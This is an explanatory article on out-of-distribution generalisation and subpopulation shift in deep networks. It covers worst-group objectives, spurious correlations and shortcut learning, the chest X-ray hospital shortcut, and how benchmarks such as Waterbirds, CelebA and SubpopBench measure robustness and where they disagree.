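# Out-of-distribution generalisation and subpopulation shift in deep networks: what training choices help and what the benchmarks measure

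## What it means for the test data to differ from the training data

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to stay accurate on data unlike the data it learned from. Deep networks, the many-layered models behind most current image and language systems, often lack it. A tumour detector that works well at the hospitals in its training set may do worse at a hospital outside it, and a speech recogniser may fail mostly on speakers whose accent was present but rare in its training data.

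A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts a label y, such as "cow". Its training examples are a sample from a training distribution, P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and label. Its test examples come from a test distribution, P_test(x, y). If the two distributions are identical, the test data are in-distribution (ID). If they differ in any way, the test data are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference is a distribution shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms this way, so a test set is OOD even if it contains the same kinds of photograph as the training set but in different proportions.

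Ordinary training depends on the two distributions being the same. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, with a high loss for a bad one. What a developer would like to minimise is the true risk, the expected loss over the data that the model will face. Nobody has those data in full, so training minimises the average loss over the n training examples instead:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With enough examples the average approaches the true risk, provided that the examples come from the distribution on which the model will work. Under a shift it approaches the risk on P_train, and more data from the same source only pin down the wrong number more precisely.

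OOD detection and adversarial robustness are related subjects that share some of this vocabulary. OOD detection aims to flag unfamiliar inputs rather than label them correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make the model fail, whereas shifts such as a new hospital or a rare accent are not deliberate.

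### New domains and changed proportions

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Under label shift, the labels change in frequency while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs with a given label, stays the same. Under concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, illustrate outdated knowledge with a language model trained before 2023, which may still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. That model needs new facts, whereas most work on OOD generalisation deals with shifts in which the correct label for an input, such as a picture of a cow, stays the same.

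Real data often fit neither covariate shift nor label shift. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient's record that combines symptoms with demographic facts such as age. Covariate shift suits inputs that cause the label, and label shift suits a label that causes the inputs, but symptoms do not cause a disease and a disease does not cause a patient's age. The difference between a rural clinic and a general hospital is their mix of patients.

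Machine learning researchers therefore use another division. In a domain shift, the test data come from a source, style or place absent from training, while in a subpopulation shift, the proportions of groups change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, typically scores the first by average error over the new domains and the second by error on the worst group. It counts a shift as a subpopulation shift only if every test group also appears in training. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) also applies the term to groups that are missing from training. This wider usage is more convenient because one formula covers both rare and absent groups, but it makes subpopulation shift harder to separate from domain shift, because a new hospital is formally a group with a training share of zero. The narrower usage has a similar problem,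 since a test domain may be present in the training data at a very low frequency.

### The mixture of groups and its worst case

A group is a subset of the data, usually one that combines a label with an attribute. If the labels are "cow" and "camel" and the attribute is the ground in the picture, grass or sand, there are four groups, and camels on grass are one of them. Let P_g be the distribution of examples within group g. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the two distributions as mixtures of the same groups:

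P_train = Σ_g α_g P_g  and  P_test = Σ_g β_g P_g

The weights α_g are the groups' shares of the training data, the weights β_g are their shares of the test data, and each set adds up to one. Only the weights may change, so images of camels on grass must come from the same distribution P_g in both datasets. Even with age and diagnosis as the groups, this assumption would fail if a rural clinic's elderly patients arrived later in their illness than a city hospital's.

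Now write L_g(f) for the average loss of model f on group g. The loss on the test distribution is Σ_g β_g L_g(f), a weighted average of the group losses. ERM minimises the same sum with α in place of β, up to sampling error. A developer who does not know β might want a model that holds up under every possible β, which sounds like an endless list of test sets to prepare for. It reduces to a short one. A weighted average can never exceed its largest member, so no choice of β gives a loss above that of the worst group, and the choice that puts all the weight on the worst group reaches it exactly. Hence

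min_f max_β Σ_g β_g L_g(f) = min_f max_g L_g(f)

and guarding against every mixture is the same as minimising the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who train networks on this objective, put the argument geometrically: the loss is linear in β, and a linear function on the set of possible mixtures has its maximum at a corner, where a single group has all the weight.

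The training shares α no longer appear on the right-hand side, so a group's rarity no longer reduces the weight of its errors. This objective is pessimistic. Nobody expects a test set made up only of camels on grass, and a model trained for that case may be less accurate on the mixtures that do occur. Sagawa and colleagues argue that groups limit this pessimism. With a looser description of the possible shifts, training can optimise for implausible distributions, whereas groups let the developer specify which correlations are suspect. The guarantee then covers only the groups that the developer thought of.

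The matching evaluation measure is worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest accuracy on any single group. Adjusted accuracy is a less strict measure that takes the unweighted mean of the group accuracies. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* that this mean equals the accuracy on a test set in which all groups have the same size.

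### A worked example

Suppose that one group makes up 95% of the data and the model gets 98% of it right, while the other makes up 5% and the model gets 40% of it right. The average accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%

which looks like a good classifier. If the same model meets a test set in which the two groups are equally large, its accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40% = 69%. The model has not changed, and neither has its accuracy on either group. Its WGA was 40% all along.

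Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove a general rule for such cases. With two groups, the change in average loss equals the change in the weaker group's share times the gap between the groups' losses. Here the share rises by 45 percentage points and the gap is 58 points, so the drop is 0.45 × 58 = 26.1 points. With more groups, the change is at most the gap between the best and worst groups times the total variation distance between α and β, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the group weights. Developers seldom control how far the group weights will move, but training choices can narrow the gap.

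Average accuracy gives little reason to narrow the gap between the groups, because at shares of 95% and 5%, a one-point gain on the large group offsets a nineteen-point loss on the small one. A second model that scored 90% on both groups would score 90% under every mixture of them. But it would score about five points lower than the first model on the original data, so anyone choosing by ordinary test accuracy would reject it.

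A network's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, and measured 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in TabPFN-3, a current network pre-trained to predict labels for the rows of a table from a set of labelled rows. In their simulation, two groups each made up 45% of the labelled rows and two others 5% each, while the test set contained all four in equal proportions. Mean group accuracy was about 66%, and worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

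### Four basic types of subpopulation shift

The weights can be uneven in several ways, and the ways do different damage. Yang and colleagues separate them by splitting P(y|x). They treat an input as a combination of core features, x_core, which determine the label, and attributes, a, which do not. In the cow and camel pictures the animal's shape is core and the ground is an attribute. Bayes' rule then gives

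P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The first factor, the core term, is how much more common the core features are among examples with label y than among examples in general. The second, the attribute term, is the same ratio for the attribute, given the core features. If it equals 1, the ground under the animal provides no information about the label beyond what the animal's shape provides. The third, the class term, is the frequency of the label. Yang and colleagues assume that the relationship between core features and label is the same in training and test data, so a subpopulation shift comes from changes in the other two terms. The scheme therefore does not cover a new scanner that changes how a tumour itself looks.

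**Spurious correlation.** A spurious feature is an attribute that goes with a label in the training data but not in the test data. Cheng and colleagues use the example of cows that mostly stand on grass and camels that mostly stand in the desert. The shift inflates the attribute term for the usual pairing and shrinks it for the unusual one. In an invented example, half the training pictures show cows, 95% of cows stand on grass, 95% of camels stand on sand, and shape and ground are unrelated within each species. One animal, whose shape alone makes it 90% likely to be a cow, is standing on sand. The chance of sand given that shape is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, so the attribute term for "cow" is 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36, and the probability of "cow" falls from 90% to 32%. That is correct for the training distribution. In a test set where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often,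 the attribute term should be 1 and the probability should stay at 90%. A classifier that had learned the training probabilities perfectly would still give 32% and label the animal a camel.

The strength of such a correlation depends on the group weights. Kim and colleagues show that if two labels are equally common and a two-valued attribute matches the label in a share ρ of examples, the correlation between attribute and label is 2ρ − 1. The correlation is 0.9 when ρ is 95% and zero when ρ is 50%. They also prove that for a model that minimises the average loss, the loss on mismatched examples minus the loss on matched ones never decreases as ρ rises.

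**Attribute imbalance** means that some attributes are much rarer than others, whatever the label. A cat-or-dog classifier has this problem if 95% of its cat photographs and 95% of its dog photographs were taken in daytime. Yang and colleagues locate the effect in the attribute term and infer lower confidence on inputs with the rare attribute. That does not follow when the imbalance is the same for every label, because the term is then 1 both by day (0.95 / 0.95) and by night (0.05 / 0.05). They also note that attributes independent of the label leave the term unbiased. The harm more likely arises in training, where the network has few photographs of cats in the dark to learn from and so estimates the core term badly for them, although the true probabilities are unchanged.

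**Class imbalance.** Some labels are much more common than others. In skin-cancer diagnosis, for example, Pan and colleagues mention that benign cases far outnumber malignant ones. The shift acts on the class term. If 95% of the training cases are benign, that term favours "benign" by 19 to 1, and the other evidence has to favour "malignant" by more than 19 to 1 to change the prediction. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the model will miss many cancers. In a clinic with the training proportions, the class term matches the true frequencies, though a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm. If the groups are the labels, statisticians call this label shift. Datasets often combine several types of shift, and Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds under all three described so far.

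In **attribute generalisation**, some attributes in the test data never occur in training. Santurkar and colleagues ask whether a model can recognise Dalmatians as dogs when the only dogs in its training pictures are Poodles and Terriers. In the mixture formula, a group that appears only in the test data has α_g = 0 and β_g > 0. If the attribute is missing for every label, the attribute term is zero divided by zero, so it is undefined. The result can be worse if the attribute is missing for only one label. If the training set has cows on grass but no camels on grass, the term for "camel" is zero, so under the training distribution an animal on grass cannot be a camel. The worst-group objective still makes sense for an absent group, but no one can compute that group's loss from the training set, so a model can do well on the group only if the core features it learned from other groups also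 apply to it.

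## Why trained networks fail on rare groups and unfamiliar inputs

As in the example of the animal on sand, a classifier can fail on a rare group even though it has learned the training distribution perfectly. Suppose that two labels are equally common and that a classifier sees two features, each of which points to one label or the other. In training, the spurious feature points to the correct label in 95% of examples and the core feature in 90%, and their errors are independent given the label. The evidence then adds up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels:

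log-odds = ± ln(0.95 / 0.05) ± ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ ± 2.9 ± 2.2

A plus sign means that the feature indicates the first label, and a minus sign means that it indicates the second. The spurious feature's term is larger, so the classifier always predicts the label that feature indicates. The core feature only changes the classifier's confidence, which is 99% when the features agree and 68% when they disagree. The classifier scores 95% overall, with 100% where the spurious feature indicates the correct label and 0% where it indicates the wrong one. A classifier that used only the core feature would score 90% in both groups, so its average accuracy would be lower.

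More data would not help, because no rule based on these two features can exceed 95% accuracy on the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, meaning that the most accurate model on the training distribution is not the one the developer wants. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying somewhat on a spurious feature can lower the in-distribution test loss.

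The conflict arises only when the core feature is the less reliable of the two. If the core feature were right 99% of the time, the most accurate classifier would follow it whenever the features disagreed. In many photographs an animal's shape identifies the species almost perfectly, yet networks still rely on the background, so the explanation must come from how networks learn.

### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

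*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. In its toy example, every training image shows either a star, at the top right or bottom left, or a moon, at the top left or bottom right. Both shape and location separate the two classes, and nothing in the training images marks shape as the intended rule. A small fully connected network learned location. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear in the other positions. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut, so architecture also affects which shortcuts a network takes.

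Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces. A linear feature needs one, since positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other. A "5-slab" feature, with five alternating bands of positive and negative examples, needs four. The researchers built inputs from one linear feature and 49 slab features, each of which determined the label by itself. To test which features a trained network used, they broke a feature's link to the label by shuffling its values among the examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features together had no effect on the predictions, although the same networks reached 100% accuracy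 on the slabs when the linear feature was absent.

They then made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. The digit was the more reliable feature, so this result could have the same explanation as the 95/90 example.

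In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every slab feature still allowed 100%. Even after a search over learning rates and other settings, the networks relied on the noisy feature and scored about 95% on test data. The ERM objective cannot explain this, because the shortcut lowered their accuracy on the training distribution itself. However, Shah and colleagues used small networks and artificial data, and they only conjecture that the effect is as extreme elsewhere.

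LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, work out how this happens in a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of data. In their model the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ (the core feature), so neither input is informative alone. A third, spurious input matches the label in all but a minority of examples, whose share is λ. The network's response to the spurious input grows first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, those examples produce only small updates, and the core feature stays suppressed. If λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data that the network could learn the core rule if the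 spurious input were absent. For a constant λ, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core rule as well, without forgetting the spurious one.

The strength of a spurious correlation affects how a network learns as well as which final solution is best. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the true label rose. According to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024), the harm a spurious correlation does depends on how often the attribute and label occur together, how easily the model can learn the attribute, and how hard the intended task is.

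### Large networks and memorised exceptions

Many networks have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the exceptions to a shortcut. They can memorise an example, meaning they fit it using incidental details that don't help with new members of its group. With 1,000 training examples in the 95/90 case, a network that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise 50 exceptions, and one that relies on the core feature 100. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that training favours the solution that requires less memorising.

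They prove a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of noise features that can serve for memorising. Among all the weight vectors w that fit the training data with a fixed margin, training converges to the direction of the shortest. When the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, the lengths satisfy

‖w_spurious‖² ≤ a + b·n_min  and  ‖w_core‖² ≥ c·n

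where n is the number of training examples, n_min is the number in the minority groups, and a, b and c are positive constants. If the minority is small enough, the solution based on the spurious feature is shorter. Under the theorem's conditions, which include a minority of at most one example in 2,001, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. A model without the noise features can get less than a quarter wrong.

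The experiments used Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. The smallest groups, waterbirds on land and blond men, each made up about 1% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share, so that all groups counted equally, and then varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest version of a ten-layer network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Versions wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of a fixed network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data. In simulated data, increasing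 model size did not harm worst-group error when the groups were equally large or the spurious feature carried no information, as the memorisation account predicts.

Larger models did worse on the worst group when trained with the weighted loss. Under ordinary ERM, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds regardless of model size, so the larger models lost the benefit of the weighting. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ERM on several image networks and on the language model BERT, and found that greater size did not hurt the worst group and sometimes helped. Larger pre-trained models did consistently better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-group regression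 model. These results give a developer who uses plain ERM no reason to choose a smaller network.

### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour

Networks with the same ordinary test accuracy may also have learned different rules. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. They trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other arbitrary details. Mean accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. For a larger network, pre-trained on 300 million images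 and fine-tuned 30 times, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on corrupted ones.

These spreads are small compared with the average loss. ResNet-50 lost about 56 points on average under pixelation, so most of the damage was common to all 50 runs and even the best seed would have recovered little of it. The seed mattered more in a test of BERT. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions to rate how similar two sentences are, and measured whether each rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and compared the results with the share of women in each occupation in US statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions,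 although all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary task. Ten versions of a detector for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set.

In the 95/90 example, a developer who wants the core rule has to give up five points of ordinary accuracy. An underspecified procedure may return a better model without that loss, but the developer needs a test outside the training distribution to recognise it.

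### Outweighed, poorly learned or never learned

A network can score poorly on a rare group because it is in any one of three states, and the remedy depends on which.

The network may have learned the core feature but given more weight to the spurious one. In the 95/90 example, setting the spurious feature's weight to zero raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 90% without the network learning any new feature. Last-layer retraining relies on this possibility. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that it works only if ordinary training has learned both features.

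The network may have learned the core feature poorly for a rare group, such as cats photographed in the dark, because it saw too few examples. Giving those photographs more weight adds no information about other cats, so the remedy is more varied examples or features learned from other data. Equalising the number of examples per group is not always enough. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that groups were harmed even in balanced data without obvious shortcuts, when one group was harder for the model to learn.

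Finally, the network may never have learned the core feature. Shah and colleagues prove that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer, where the weights on a slab feature barely move from their random starting values. A new last layer then has no useful features to work with. The features have to change, for instance through training data in which the shortcut fails often enough to affect what the network learns.

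### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from an Indiana hospital network. They trained a neural network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

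The hospital was an easy shortcut. A network trained to identify it was correct on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two systems and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When the rate was 5% in both, the AUC was 0.739 on the two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the two systems and 0.641 in Indiana. The internal gain did not transfer to Indiana, but it is less certain that the model became worse there, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence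 intervals overlap.

The original network, trained jointly on both hospital systems, had apparently learned as much about pneumonia as networks trained on each system alone, and the hospital signal inflated its score when the test mixed the two systems. Its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, close to the single-system networks' 0.802 and 0.750. These results suggest that Geirhos and colleagues are wrong to describe it as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". However, the single-system networks may also have used shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

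General photograph collections contain similar signals. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet so that an image's compression settings partly revealed its class, then trained ResNet-50 on the result. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images and rose on test images compressed in the same class-specific way. Weak links caused no noticeable loss, and the natural link in ImageNet is weak. They also trained several networks, each on a different set of 6.4 million captioned web images. The network whose training images had the strongest link between camera settings and subject was the most easily misled by camera type.

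## Datasets that test rare groups, and whether they agree

Researchers could measure the hospital shortcut because every X-ray came with a record of its hospital. Measuring worst-group accuracy always requires an attribute label like this as well as a class label. Few datasets have both, so most research on rare groups uses the same handful. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, which all date from 2019 or earlier.

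### Four standard datasets

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds, such as gulls and terns, and waterfowl, such as mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lists the resulting groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, for a total of 4,795 images.

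Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets have half of each kind of bird on each background. If waterbirds are about as common in the test set as in training, its 5,794 images include about 670 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 90% on them has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. With the training proportions, there would be about 70 such images and the standard error would be three times as large. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, so their 97.3% for ordinary training estimates accuracy on a test set with the same skew as the training set.

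Sagawa and colleagues point out that a balanced validation set also makes choosing training settings easier than it would be in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports erratic results for several correction methods and attributes them to validation sets with only two examples per minority group.

The CelebA photographs are unaltered and came with labels for hair colour and gender. About 44% of the 162,770 training images show non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Mind the GAP*). The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images, far more than the 56 of waterbirds on land.

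The correlation between gender and blond hair in CelebA is also much weaker than the one in Waterbirds, where the background alone identifies the kind of bird 95% of the time. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. Gender can change the best guess only in combination with other evidence, for instance when the hair colour is ambiguous. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless found that ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

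For each pair of sentences in MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation, so the attribute is whether the second sentence includes "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest of the six groups, entailment pairs with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. These scores are not comparable with ordinary MultiNLI results, because the official test labels are not public and Sagawa and colleagues made their own split.

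The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic internet comments, and the attribute is a mention of one of eight demographic identities, such as "female" or "Muslim". A model that associates these words with toxicity will flag harmless comments. Yang and colleagues keep the eight identities separate, while *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) merges them into a single yes-or-no attribute. Worst-group scores from the two versions are not comparable, since the score for a merged group can be high even when the score for one identity within it is low.

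*Avoiding Spurious Correlations* shows that the groups in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in the data, so a model with high worst-group accuracy may still rely on an unlabelled cue.

### Mislabelled birds

Some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some backgrounds already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They also found landbirds labelled "waterbird", which they attributed to similar species names. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds. The likely cause is a text search for "tern", which also matches "Eastern" and "Western".

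Only three of the 200 species are mislabelled, but the errors are concentrated in an important test group, waterbirds on land. About half of these species' test images have a land background, and they would make up roughly 6% or 7% of that group. A network that ignores the background and classifies a towhee by its resemblance to other songbirds is marked wrong.

After correcting both faults, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ordinary training, which they compare with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. The label errors probably account for only part of this 20.8-point difference, because the two figures also come from different training runs. On uncorrected images, ordinary training scored 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) and 69.1% in one of Yang and colleagues'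 experiments. Sagawa and colleagues' own results for ordinary training ranged from 6.7% to 60.0%, depending on how they regularised the network.

### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues combined twelve datasets into a benchmark called SubpopBench and trained over 10,000 models on them with 20 algorithms, including ERM, several kinds of rebalancing, augmentation and invariance penalties. For each algorithm they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. Most image models started from a pre-trained ResNet-50 and the models for general text from BERT. They ran the experiments with group labels in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, and in neither. Without group labels, the algorithms treat each class as a group.

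| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group | Shift types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 3,498 | 56 | spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 71,629 | 1,387 | spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoors or outdoors | 2,276 | 789 | 196 | spurious correlation |
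| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | six contexts, such as grass | 62,657 | 811 | 0 | attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalisation |
| ImageNetBG | nine kinds of object | no labels | 183,006 | – | – | attribute generalisation |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of living thing | no labels | 39,780 | – | – | attribute generalisation |
| MultiNLI | relation of two sentences | negation | 206,175 | 67,376 | 1,521 | attribute imbalance |
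| CivilComments | toxic or not | identity mentioned | 148,304 | 31,282 | 1,003 | attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| MIMIC-CXR | healthy or ill, from X-ray | race and gender | 303,591 | 68,575 | 7,846 | attribute imbalance |
| CheXpert | healthy or ill, from X-ray | race and gender | 167,093 | 51,606 | 506 | attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CXRMultisite | pneumonia, from X-ray | hospital | 338,134 | 299,089 | 574 | spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
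| MIMICNotes | death, from clinical notes | gender | 16,149 | 8,359 | 676 | class imbalance |

The X-rays in MIMIC-CXR come from a Boston hospital and those in CheXpert from Stanford. CXRMultisite combines the two to recreate the hospital shortcut, so that 90% of its pneumonia patients are from Boston and 90% of its healthy patients are from Stanford. MIMICNotes uses the notes from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital.

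Assigning datasets to shift types involves some judgement. Sagawa and colleagues chose MultiNLI for its spurious correlation, but Yang and colleagues list it only under attribute imbalance, since about 93% of the pairs have no negation. The association between attribute and label, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.87 in Waterbirds, 0.31 in CelebA and 0.25 in MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues count CelebA as a case of spurious correlation but not MultiNLI, although the two have similar values, both far below that of Waterbirds.

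### Rankings that disagree

Bell and colleagues analysed the published SubpopBench scores and found that the datasets often rank methods differently, which matters to a developer using these results to choose one. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, a form of last-layer retraining called deep feature reweighting (DFR), was the second worst on NICO++. Scores on the WILDS datasets were similarly inconsistent.

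The NICO++ example is weaker evidence than it appears. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test images for each combination of object and context. An accuracy of 35% on 50 images has a standard error of almost 7 points, which is larger than the 5.8-point standard deviation of the scores across methods. Some groups must be smaller, because two of the methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images. The reversal also depends on which published results one uses, since DFR was the best method on both datasets in Yang and colleagues' experiments without group labels.

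### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues then asked which datasets are valid tests of methods against spurious correlations. They propose three requirements:

1. Ordinary training must fail on some group. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups.
2. Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
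3. Datasets that pose a similar problem must rank the methods alike.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular OOD benchmarks lack the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Yang and colleagues had used mutual information, which compares how often a label y and an attribute a occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

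I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) log [ P(y, a) / (P(y) P(a)) ]

It is zero if the two are independent. But it depends only on the labels, and a network can exploit an attribute only if it can detect it in the input. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, the mutual information would be the same and there would be no shortcut. Bell and colleagues therefore use a statistic that depends on the model:

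K = log [ P(Y_worst | X_worst, M_RW) / P(Y_worst | X_worst, M_ERM) ]

Here X_worst and Y_worst are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a network with ordinary training, and M_RW is the same network trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. If the reweighted network gives an image's correct label a probability of 80% and the ordinary network gives it 20%, the log ratio for that image is ln 4, or about 1.4. A K near zero means that reweighting makes little difference to predictions on the worst group, and a negative K means that it makes them worse.

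K changed as it should when Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. It fell as they added noise to the backgrounds and rose as they added noise to the birds, while the mutual information stayed constant. They also made two new datasets as controls. Citybirds replaces the Waterbirds backgrounds with urban and rural scenes and has the same K. Animals vs Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, and so the same mutual information, but a much lower K. Its attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a linear classifier on a pre-trained network's features could not detect.

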